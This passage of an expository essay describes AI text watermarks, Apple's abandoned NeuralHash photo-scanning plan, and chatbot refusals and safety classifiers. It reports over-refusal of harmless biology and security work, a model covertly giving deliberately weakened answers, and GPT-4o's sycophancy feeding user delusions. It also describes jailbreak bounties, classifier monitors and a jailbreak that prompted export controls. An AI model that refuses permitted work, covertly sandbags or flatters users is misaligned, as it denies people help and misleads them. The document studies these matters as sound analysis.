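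Desyatirikov showed one way this could happen. SynthID-Text does not watermark a word if the context just before it has already occurred. If a company's software also counts context in the user's prompt, copying a number from the prompt turns off the watermark in the place the test checks.

He then gave Fable 40-digit numbers with spaces between the digits and asked it to write them without spaces, then choose among plums, limes, dates and kiwis. The final digit changed the probability of Fable's preferred fruit by up to 57 percentage points, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that were not yet supposed to carry a watermark. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than for others, which broke a condition of the research plan. An unmarked open model also showed a shift of 59 points under similar conditions. After Anthropic marked the two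 comparison models, one of them showed a shift as large as Fable's without any refusals. This makes a watermark the most likely explanation, but the planned test remained inconclusive.

A regulator would therefore need a company's key or detector to enforce the law. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it would soon offer a detection service, but Desyatirikov had no access to one. For the same reason, a text watermark could stop working without customers noticing, whereas anyone can see that a car will not start.

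### Why legislators required a breakable technique

The EU law requires marks to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable "as far as this is technically feasible", which leaves room for the weaknesses researchers had found. It also does not limit companies to watermarking. The legislators set a goal and left the choice of methods to the code and the companies, much as Karnofsky recommends for AI laws in general.

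A watermark that can be removed can still be useful for labelling, even if it is useless for preventing copying. SDMI needed to stop almost every skilled attacker, because one unmarked copy of a song could spread across the internet. Removing the label from an AI image affects only that image and its copies, so marks on millions of other images still work. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* argues that a realistic aim is to make evasion harder so that people can identify most AI-generated content, and that watermarks will probably work mainly for popular models and be of limited use when the stakes are high.

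The main objection is that the people who cause the most harm have the strongest reasons to remove a mark. A propagandist can rewrite the text or run an open model on a private computer and often turn off the watermarking code. Puccetti suggests building marks into the weights of open models instead, but people can retrain those models. The rule will probably do more to inform readers about ordinary AI content than to stop organised disinformation, though preventing disinformation is one of its purposes.

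The alternatives to watermarking also have serious weaknesses. Metadata is lost when someone pastes a sentence into an email, and a detector without a key has to infer authorship from style. Puccetti found that watermarking takes little computing power compared with running the AI and does not significantly lower the quality of text. A legislator could reasonably prefer watermarking to no signal at all, even while accepting that some marks would fail.

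The music failure seems to have had little influence on this choice. SDMI's watermarks failed to control copying, and the same weakness matters less for labelling. This lack of influence is at most weak evidence that early failures are harmless, because the public never used SDMI's watermarks. The challenge exposed their weakness before any customer had bought a player that depended on them. Drivers and truck owners, by contrast, discovered the faults of interlocks and antilock brakes in vehicles they already owned.

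The EU required text watermarks, or something equivalent, before anyone had published a field trial of how well detectors work on text that people have edited and shared. In that respect the rule resembles the 1975 truck brake standard. The danger is smaller than it was with the brakes, because a missing watermark usually leaves a reader no worse off than before the law. The danger grows if people start to treat unmarked text as proof of human authorship, or marked text as proof of cheating.

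## Apple's plan to scan photos for child abuse images

Apple's photo-scanning plan, like the music industry's watermarks, failed before any customer used it. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse as their owners uploaded them to iCloud, its online storage service. Within two weeks, programmers had shown that the software could match two unrelated images. Apple paused the plan in September and abandoned it in December 2022. Critics had also objected from the start that governments could use the system to search for other kinds of content, and more accurate matching would not have addressed that objection.

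### How the system would have worked

Many companies already search their servers for abuse images by comparing uploaded photos with a list of images that child-safety organisations have confirmed as illegal. Apple wanted to make the comparison on the phone, an approach called client-side scanning.

The phone would first compute a numerical fingerprint of each photo with a program called NeuralHash. The program was meant to give the same fingerprint to an image and to cropped, resized or black-and-white copies of it. An exact file check would miss a copy saved with slightly different compression, as Eclectic Light's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* explains.

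The phone would then compare this fingerprint with an encrypted list of fingerprints of known abuse images. Child-safety organisations would supply the list, because Apple could not legally hold the images. In its security review of the design, Apple (2021) promised to use only fingerprints that at least two organisations under different governments had submitted independently. The encryption would prevent the phone from determining whether a photo matched. The phone would pack the hidden result and a small copy of the photo into a "safety voucher", then upload the voucher with the original.

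Apple could open the vouchers only if an account passed a threshold, which it planned to set at 30 matches. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) illustrates the threshold technique with a secret split into a thousand shares, where any ten reveal it and any nine reveal nothing. Below the threshold, Apple also could not count an account's matches, because phones would mix in dummy vouchers.

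Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would test the small copies of the matching photos with a second, secret fingerprint method. Employees would then look at the copies. If they confirmed the images showed abuse, Apple would disable the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. Phones that did not use iCloud Photos would not check any photos.

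### Why a threshold makes chance errors rare

Apple compared 100 million harmless photos with fingerprints from NCMEC's collection and found three false matches. It found none among about 500,000 pornographic images of adults. At three errors per 100 million, checking 10,000 photos in each of a billion accounts would still produce about 300,000 false matches, so reporting people after a single match would have been reckless.

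To choose the threshold, Apple assumed a worse rate of one error per million photos. It called this a margin of two orders of magnitude, although the true factor is about 33. If a library has *n* photos and each has the same independent chance *p* of a false match, the expected number of false matches is λ = *np*. When λ is well below 1,

chance of at least *k* false matches ≈ λᵏ / *k*!,

where *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. With 10,000 photos and Apple's assumed rate, λ is 0.01:

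| Matches needed | Chance of wrongly flagging one account | Accounts wrongly flagged, out of a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | About 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 20,000 | About 50,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 6 million | About 165 |
| 4 | 1 in 2.4 billion | Fewer than one |
| 30 | Less than 1 in 10⁹² | None |

Apple aimed to keep the risk for any account below one in a trillion. Under the same assumptions, a threshold of 30 would meet that target even for a library of more than 5 million photos. Apple said it had deliberately assumed that every library was larger than the largest real one.

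The calculation depends on errors being independent, and they may not be. People often take many nearly identical photos of the same thing, and NeuralHash was designed to give such photos the same fingerprint, so one subject could produce many false matches. Apple included the second fingerprint and the human reviewers partly to catch such errors.

The threshold also dealt with the problem that most of a detector's flags are wrong when very few accounts hold abuse images. Suppose one account in a million held enough known abuse images to pass the threshold. Among a billion accounts, the system could correctly flag up to 1,000, and at one error per trillion accounts it would almost certainly flag no innocent ones. But the system would have had more false negatives. It would never have flagged someone with 20 known images, or someone with thousands of new ones not yet on any list.

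### From announcement to withdrawal

Apple announced the plan on August 5, 2021. Four days later it published a six-page reply to critics, according to Axios' *Apple's child safety moves stir praise and protests* (2021). The following week, a programmer published what appeared to be a working copy of NeuralHash. Within hours, someone else had produced two clearly different images with the same fingerprint, as Vice reported. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) then described two pairs of unrelated photos in a large public collection that shared a fingerprint by accident.

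The few accidental pairs are consistent with Apple's error figures, because a million photos form about 500 billion possible pairs. The deliberate collision was more serious because it suggested that someone could send an innocent person images that the phone would count as matches.

Apple told Vice that the programmers had analysed a generic version of NeuralHash, and that the second fingerprint existed to catch such tricks. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have the same weakness. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at Berkeley, thought that an attacker could do little except annoy Apple's reviewers with junk images. Weaver seems right about false accusations, because an attacker would have had to get about 30 such images into the victim's library, defeat the secret second fingerprint check and then fool a reviewer.

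Apple's extra checks could not help with abuse images that the phone failed to match. In November 2021, researchers at Imperial College London reported that slightly altered images could escape detection almost every time, according to the Free Speech Project's *Release of proposed Apple surveillance software to fight child sexual abuse delayed* (2021). Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later found high rates of both false matches and misses in Apple's NeuralHash, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. They also found weaknesses in Microsoft's widely used fingerprinting tool, PhotoDNA, and doubted that either tool suits scanning on phones.

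On September 3, 2021, Apple paused the plan, saying it would "collect input and make improvements". Digital rights groups still held protests at Apple stores later that month. Apple never released an improved version or ran a public field trial, and in December 2022 it told Wired that it had dropped the plan.

### An objection that better accuracy could not answer

Before the collision, 9to5Mac (2021) had already reported on August 9 that the main objection of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and others was that a repressive government could supply fingerprints of images it wanted to suppress, such as the photograph of a man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square.

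That October, fourteen security researchers developed the argument in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They credited Apple with using some of the best people in the field, but concluded that it had still not achieved a secure, trustworthy and effective design. They noted that antivirus software also scans a device, but it works for the owner, whereas client-side scanning works against the owner. They compared client-side scanning to a wiretap on everybody, including people not suspected of a crime. Once phones can check photos against a secret list, only policy limits what goes on the list. The researchers also warned that criminals, hostile states or abusive partners could exploit the scanning software.

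Apple stressed that it had not trained NeuralHash on abuse images and that the program tests only whether two images are the same. The program could therefore match any picture whose fingerprint someone added to the list. Eric Rescorla, then at the browser maker Mozilla, wrote on his blog, Educated Guesswork, that Apple had chosen not to scan photos that never left the phone, but that nothing in the design prevented it from doing so.

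Apple answered that it would refuse any demand to add other images to its list, ship the same list to every phone in the world, and let outside auditors confirm where the list came from. To add a political image secretly, a government would need help from an organisation under another government, and would then have to coerce Apple's reviewers into reporting it. These protections are good against secret tampering but much weaker against an open law. If a large country required Apple to search for other material, the company could refuse only by defying the law or leaving the market.

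Child-safety groups thought that this fear should not decide the matter. ECPAT's *Thank you, Apple, for showing what more is possible to protect children* (2021), a letter with more than 50 signatories, called state pressure on technology companies a "wholly distinct issue" that needed its own remedy. The groups wrote that detection helps police find children who are still being abused, and that survivors suffer further harm each time images of their abuse circulate. They added that companies had sent NCMEC 21,751,085 reports in 2020, only 265 of them from Apple. The number of reports depends mainly on how hard a company looks, so it is a poor measure of how much abuse material was on iCloud, but it does show that Apple was doing far less than others. After the pause, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that compiles lists of abuse images, urged Apple not to abandon the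 plan.

The two sides disagreed about whether anyone could limit such a tool to one purpose, which no accuracy test could settle. A flawless scanning tool would have met much the same opposition, as would a flawless seat-belt interlock, whose critics objected to compulsion as well as to faulty sensors.

### Apple's explanation in 2023

In August 2023 Sarah Gardner, the leader of a new campaign group called the Heat Initiative, asked Apple why it had dropped a plan that she believed would have removed millions of abuse images from iCloud. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied on August 31. The German news site netzpolitik.org published his full reply in *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan* (Pitz).

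Neuenschwander wrote that Apple could not carry out the plan "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users". He argued that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. It could also create demand for searches of other content and of encrypted messages, and a system built for one government might have to serve others. He asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political or religious material. In 2021 Apple had answered that question with its two-government rule and audits.

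Neuenschwander did not mention the colliding images or any other flaw in NeuralHash. His only argument about errors was that other companies' scanning had caught innocent people sharing ordinary pictures of their babies. A parent's new photo is not on a list of known images, so those cases probably involved software that tries to recognise abuse in new images. Apple's plan did not use such software to find suspects. He was therefore citing the failures of one kind of scanner as a reason to reject another, which comes close to spillover. However, the rest of the letter suggests that Apple would have made the same decision without this argument.

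Apple's public reasons for pulling back from the plan may not have been its real ones, since it had a reputation for privacy to protect. In *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning*, TidBITS suspected that Apple's staff had disagreed about the plan from the start, and that the criticism gave the plan's opponents inside the company the upper hand.

### The milder tool that Apple kept

Apple had announced a second scanning tool, Communication Safety, on the same day in 2021. It blurs nude pictures that a child receives or tries to send in the Messages app, warns the child and offers help. Apple originally planned to let parents of children under 13 receive a notice if the child viewed or sent the picture anyway. The version Apple kept does not tell parents when it finds nudity, according to AppleInsider.

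Apple released the tool in December 2021 and later switched it on by default for all child accounts. By 2023 Apple was extending it to video and to other ways of sharing pictures, offering adults a similar warning, and letting other companies build it into their apps.

Communication Safety also examines pictures on the phone, but it must judge whether an unfamiliar image contains nudity. This is harder than NeuralHash's task, so the tool presumably makes more mistakes. But a false positive only blurs a harmless picture, and the phone sends no report to Apple or the police. The tool's survival is good evidence that most critics of the abandoned plan objected to scanning that could report a phone's owner, not to all scanning on a phone. However, the tool cannot replace the abandoned plan, because it does nothing about abuse images that an adult has stored.

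### Lawsuits over the decision not to scan

Apple's withdrawal of the plan also led to an advertising campaign and a lawsuit against it. The Heat Initiative raised $2 million for advertisements accusing Apple of allowing abuse images on iCloud, according to Techdirt's *Apple Irritates Interest Groups, Law Enforcement With Its (Reasonable) Refusal*. In 2024 two abuse survivors, using the names Amy and Jessica, sued the company. They wanted to represent about 2,680 people and sought $32.8 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责* (2026). They argued in part that Apple had announced a way to find the images and then dropped it.

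In July 2026 Judge Noël Wise dismissed the suit for the second time and barred the plaintiffs from bringing the same claims again. She held that Section 230 protected Apple and that no federal law required the company to search for the images. Section 230 is a federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. She wrote that the victims "deserve better", according to Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures*, and called on Apple and lawmakers to act. The plaintiffs were considering an appeal.

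West Virginia's attorney general filed a similar suit in February 2026, which the state describes as the first by a government body. In July a federal court sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court*). By publishing a detailed design, Apple gave later plaintiffs evidence that it could have done more. These cases may lead other companies to decide that it is safer never to propose an unfinished safeguard.

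### Private messages in Britain and the EU

Apple planned to scan stored photos, but governments were interested in using the same technique on private messages. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so a company can search it only on one of their devices. A Techdirt writer thought governments had hoped Apple's voluntary scanning would help them demand the same of other companies.

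In Britain, the Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, about eight weeks after Neuenschwander's letter. It lets the regulator, Ofcom, order services to use approved technology to find abuse material, including in private messages. In 2021 Abelson and colleagues noted that the draft law would also have required the blocking of some legal speech, so they used the term "targeted" rather than "illegal" content. Wired noted in 2023 that Apple's new position was relevant to the British debate. That September a minister told Parliament that Ofcom would issue such an order only where it was technically feasible, but the power stayed in the Act. Apple's letter was at most one influence on that statement, since WhatsApp and Signal, two encrypted messaging services, had been threatening for months to leave the country.

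In 2022, after Apple had paused its plan, the European Commission proposed a law that would have allowed orders to scan encrypted messages. Apple's difficulties evidently did not deter the Commission and were more useful to opponents of the proposal, who call it "Chat Control". In its 2023 letter, Apple argued that no one could run a scanning system safely, although it had once designed one. Pitz presented the letter as support for those who considered such scanning a serious threat to privacy and security.

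EU governments dropped compulsory scanning from their own position in November 2025, according to a report quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). In July 2026 the EU renewed temporary rules that let companies scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until April 3, 2028. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo do so, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). These companies would have faced more pressure to stop if Apple's failure had discredited every search for abuse images.

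By late 2026 negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages from the permanent law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They still disagreed about everything else that mattered:

| | Most governments and the Commission | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Whose messages | Any user's | Specific suspects' |
| Who decides | The company | A judge |
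| What to look for | Known images, and for many governments also new images and grooming | Known images only |

A document leaked on December 1 then showed that Ireland, which was chairing the governments' side, had proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow scanning on people's devices, Reuter reports. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against the governments' plans, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* by the campaigner and former MEP Breyer (2026). The IWF instead pressed Ireland to finish the law without delay, O'Keeffe (2026) reported in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*. The last round of talks was due on December 8.

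Apple's plan probably had a small effect on this dispute. It gave opponents a well-documented example, and the 2021 paper by Abelson and colleagues is still part of the debate. But the arguments of late 2026 are about mass surveillance, judges and suspicion, and Europeans would be having them even if Apple had never written NeuralHash. Technical doubts also remain. Nobody has publicly shown in a field trial that scanning on phones works reliably, so a legislator who rejects it over its accuracy may be judging an immature tool fairly. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash is still installed on Apple's devices, for a purpose the company has not disclosed.

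## Refusals and content filters in chatbots and image generators

Apple withdrew its scanning plan before anyone had used it, but AI companies released faulty filters to millions of people and adjusted them later. In 2023 and 2024, chatbots refused harmless questions, and Google's Gemini drew some historical figures as the wrong race. Companies have since reduced refusals of everyday and political questions. They have also added new filters against dangerous requests, and biologists and security engineers now complain about those.

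### Training and separate classifiers

A company can make a chatbot refuse in two ways. The first is training. After a language model has learned to write, developers train it further on examples of good and bad answers, including refusals of dangerous requests. The model then writes the refusal itself. Because it learns from examples, it may react to alarming words rather than to what the person wants, and developers usually have to train it again to correct this.

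The other way is to add a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system. It reads the request, the answer or both and scores how likely they are to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the company's software blocks the answer or sends the request to a weaker model. Engineers can move the threshold or replace the classifier without retraining the chatbot.

Chatbots display their answers as they write them, so a classifier has to judge unfinished text. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe one built at Anthropic. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, it estimates the probability *p* that the complete answer will be harmful. The software stops an answer of *T* tokens if

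max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*_T) > *τ*,

where *τ* is the threshold. One high estimate is enough, because the software can't take back text that the user has already seen. A long harmless answer therefore has more chances to set off the filter than a short one.

Classifiers are much better than training alone at stopping jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. In an automated test on chemical weapons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of jailbreaks with training alone and more than 95% with classifiers added. The test used only deliberate attacks, so the 14% doesn't measure how well training handles someone who asks a dangerous question directly.

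### Chatbots that refused harmless questions

In 2023 programmers complained that chatbots would not explain how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Researchers included that question in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions published the same year. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them. A small version of its successor, Llama 3 (2024), refused to create a website with "debatable content". *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) cites this refusal as an example of a model reacting to surface signs of risk.

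The wording of refusals probably made them more irritating. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 refusals in which OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% of them were identical. A user who got the same sentence each time could not tell whether the model had misread the question or the company had banned the subject. Newer models vary their wording more and usually give a reason.

### Gemini's pictures of people

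In early February 2024 Google began letting users of its Gemini chatbot generate images, including ones of people. Users soon found that it drew America's founders and German soldiers of the Second World War as people of colour. Fox Business reported in *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* that the images often played down or ignored white people. On February 22, about three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

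The next day Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known faults of image generators, such as producing violent pictures or showing only one ethnic group. A request for football players was supposed to produce a range of people. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests entirely.

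Only the refusals were false positives in the ordinary sense. The historical images came from an anti-bias measure that altered pictures it should not have changed. Both faults suggest that the tool was immature, since a few dozen requests for historical scenes would probably have exposed the problem. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned.

Google began restoring the feature in late August 2024, about six months after the pause, using a new image model and starting with paying customers. Narrower restrictions replaced the pause, and the model still refused to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children.

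### The charge of "woke AI"

The Gemini images became a standard example for conservatives who accused AI companies of political bias. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the subject, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order criticizes a major AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers. It does not name Google, but it obviously refers to Gemini.

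The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It applies to government purchases and says that the federal government should hesitate to regulate models sold to everyone else. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts.

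The images were probably not the main reason for the order. Elon Musk was warning about "woke" AI in December 2022, more than a year before Google launched the feature, and others complained through 2023 that ChatGPT gave left-wing answers. These critics objected to the values they saw in the models, so a more accurate filter that enforced the same values would not have satisfied them. Gemini's images were an example that anyone could understand at a glance, and they may have helped persuade people who had no settled view.

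### ChatGPT's safety router

OpenAI faced a different protest in September 2025, when it began moving some ChatGPT conversations to a stricter model. The company had been under pressure over GPT-4o, an older model so agreeable that it had contributed to users' delusions, according to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*. Many of GPT-4o's devoted fans had objected in August when GPT-5 replaced it as the default.

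OpenAI first described the router as a protection for people in "acute distress". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said that it covered sensitive and emotional topics in general, The Decoder reported. The router could switch models for a single message, and users found out only if they asked the chatbot which model was answering.

Subscribers could not turn the router off. One complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. Other users and some experts welcomed the change. OpenAI gave itself 120 days to improve the system. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" and would relax the limits for adults.

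Better detection of distress would have reduced unnecessary switches, but it would not have satisfied people who thought adults should choose their own model, or those who were attached to GPT-4o and disliked any replacement. The secrecy also left users unsure whether a disappointing answer came from the model they had chosen or from one the router had substituted, so some probably blamed the router for their chosen model's answers.

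### Did companies change their models or only their marketing?

Soon after the Gemini episode, companies began advertising that their new models refused less often. Anthropic did so with Claude 3 in March 2024, and Meta with Llama 3 in April. Claude 3 launched 11 days after Google's pause, too soon for the Gemini images to have caused the change. Complaints about Anthropic's earlier models are a better explanation.

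In April 2025 Meta said that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. This was three months before the executive order, but Meta may have been responding to the views of the Trump administration, which had taken office in January. Customer complaints and competition between companies also encouraged fewer refusals, so it is hard to say how much of the drop was due to politics.

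Independent tests show that the models themselves changed. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six recent models on several sets of harmless questions. On one set, XSTest, the models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the questions, whereas Llama 2 refused 38% in 2023. Different researchers produced these results and scored the answers differently, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

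The improvement may be smaller than XSTest suggests, because developers have had three years to train models on questions like these. On FalseReject, a newer set of harmless questions designed to be hard to judge, the same models refused 15% to 45% of them.

Companies still differ greatly. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* compared 21 models on OR-Bench, a large collection of questions that sound harmful but are not, and found refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.7%. These rates had almost no correlation with how often a model complied with harmful requests (*r* = −0.03), so the models that refused more harmless questions were not generally safer. Some companies have found better trade-offs than others, but loosening the threshold of any one classifier to block fewer harmless requests still lets more harmful ones through.

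Refusals have also shifted from the model to separate classifiers. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* found that a classifier stopped Claude Opus 5 from answering 17.4% of the hardest OR-Bench questions, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of its over-refusals came from a type of filter that most chatbots did not have in 2023. A company can thus truthfully say that its model refuses less often, even if its customers are blocked more often.

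### Anthropic's classifiers, from 44% to 0.05%

The best-documented repair is Anthropic's work on classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues began with a prototype that put resisting jailbreaks ahead of almost everything else. They invited 405 people to attack it, and offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get it to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. None found a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's answer to count as a success.

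Anthropic's prototype classifier refused about 44% of ordinary traffic from Claude's website, so no company could have sold it. The researchers added more harmless subjects to the classifier's written rules, which Anthropic calls its constitution, and used the rules to generate more varied training examples. They also reset the thresholds, first fixing limits on false positives and then choosing the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits, much as Jabarian and Imas recommend for text detectors.

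| Version | Weapons covered | Refusals per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | About 4,400 |
| Improved version | Same as the prototype | About 174 |
| Improved version with narrower rules | Chemical only | 38 more than without classifiers |
| Version of January 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | 5 |

The third row comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the extra 0.38% is 19 conversations, an increase Anthropic noted was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals of chemistry questions, as expected from a filter for chemical weapons. Running the chatbot with the classifiers also took 23.7% more computing, a large expense for a company that answers millions of questions a day.

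Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both problems. They replaced the classifier that saw only the request with one that evaluates the answer in the context of the request. They then put a linear probe in front of it. This check takes very little compute and uses the chatbot's internal activity as it writes, so it needs no second model. The probe averages its estimates over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not end a harmless answer. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the software then combines the two scores.

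The team compared four systems:

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

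Anthropic says the final system uses about 1% as much computing as the chatbot itself. The refusal figure comes from real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. The classifier ran in the background without blocking anyone, so this was close to a field trial.

The refusal rate improved less than Anthropic's comparison of 0.05% with an earlier 0.38% suggests, because the earlier figure counted conversations and came from a different classifier. In the same comparison as the 0.05% figure, the older system's rate was 0.073%. The gain in security is also uncertain. Attackers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The clearest result is the reduction in computation.

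Dangerous requests are rare, so most of the 0.05% of requests that the classifier refuses could still be harmless, and the mistakes would affect a small group. If biologists and chemists sent 1% of all requests, and every refused request came from them, the classifier would refuse 5% of their requests.

The 44% failure did Anthropic little harm because paid attackers, not customers, used the prototype. Google's customers, by contrast, found Gemini's faults themselves and shared them online.

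### Fable 5 and its deliberately broad filter

Anthropic chose to accept far more false positives when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to a less capable model. Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. A session can contain many requests, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05%.

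Biologists had a much worse experience than the average suggests because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, as it explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Its tests indicated that Fable could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never asked about biology.

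Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking became a running joke. Some users also reported that sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. In August, the company announced that fallbacks to a weaker model on biology questions had fallen by about 85% in its tests. People could now ask about symptoms or lab results far more freely. Fable still handed virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, which made it unsuitable for professional research in biology.

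The 85% figure measures fallbacks, not errors. Most of the requests that Fable began to answer were probably harmless, but the announcement doesn't give the number of dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic says only that it checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful content and on dual-use content, which has both beneficial and dangerous uses.

Fable 5.1 followed in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. It also repeated the 85% figure for biology, which probably refers to the August improvement. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. Losing customers gives a company a strong reason to make its filters more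 precise, but also a reason to weaken them.

One of Fable's restrictions drew anger even though Anthropic estimated that it affected only about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had limited the model's help with some AI research without telling users, who could receive a deliberately weakened answer and take it for the model's best effort. Critics thought that users should either get what they ask for or be told that they won't. As with ChatGPT's router, critics objected to the secrecy, so a low error rate did not address their complaint.

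Meanwhile the US government was pushing for stricter filters against dangerous requests. In June 2026 it imposed export controls after someone found a jailbreak for Fable 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. So the administration that had attacked "woke" chatbots in 2025 penalised Anthropic a year later because the company's safeguard was too easy to defeat. The anger over Gemini had evidently not turned the administration against content filters in general.

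### Complaints from biologists and security engineers

Some professionals still find the filters hard to work with. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models how a soap-like plant compound helps to remove human DNA from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did all the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A colleague expert in the subject gave the best open-weight answers 85% and Opus 5's answer 75%. This was a single question, but it shows that a user may lose little by switching to another model.

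Security work causes even more trouble, because proving that a flaw is dangerous often means writing an attack that exploits it. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), published in August on the blog of Cisco's security group Talos, warned that refusals slow down teams during live incidents, while attackers use models without restrictions. In November, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) described how Claude Code found a security flaw in the blogger's own product and was then stopped from making the one-line repair.

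Anthropic and OpenAI both offer verification programmes that give approved security professionals fewer refusals. techtipsy objected to Anthropic's because applicants wait several business days, hand over identity documents and lose any exemption from data retention. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *ШІ все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), even approved users say the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

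Internet filters in American libraries are an older example of a safeguard that spread despite well-known false positives. In 2000 Congress required libraries that took certain federal internet funding to use software that blocked obscene images and, for children, other harmful ones. A trial court found that the filters also blocked many thousands of lawful pages. In 2003 the Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three in *United States v. American Library Association*, partly because an adult could ask a librarian to unblock a page or turn the filter off. Many libraries then installed filters to keep the funding, though some gave it up. Engineers repaired the cockpit alarms while a mandate stayed in force, whereas library filters spread mainly because of the funding and because librarians could quickly undo mistaken blocks. AI verification programmes also give users a way past mistaken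 blocks, but they take much longer than asking a librarian.

Some teams have stopped applying for access and run open models on their own computers. Chris Thompson, who heads the security company RemoteThreat, told InternetUA that strict filters push law-abiding researchers towards Chinese models such as GLM. Another company, Crowdfense, keeps its search for flaws on local systems, partly for confidentiality, because an undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars. It might not send that work to an outside company even if the filter never made a mistake.

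People hear much less about the filters' successes. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). Cases like this make it reasonable for a company to keep a filter that often annoys biologists, but they do not show that the filter has to block questions about preparing clinical samples.

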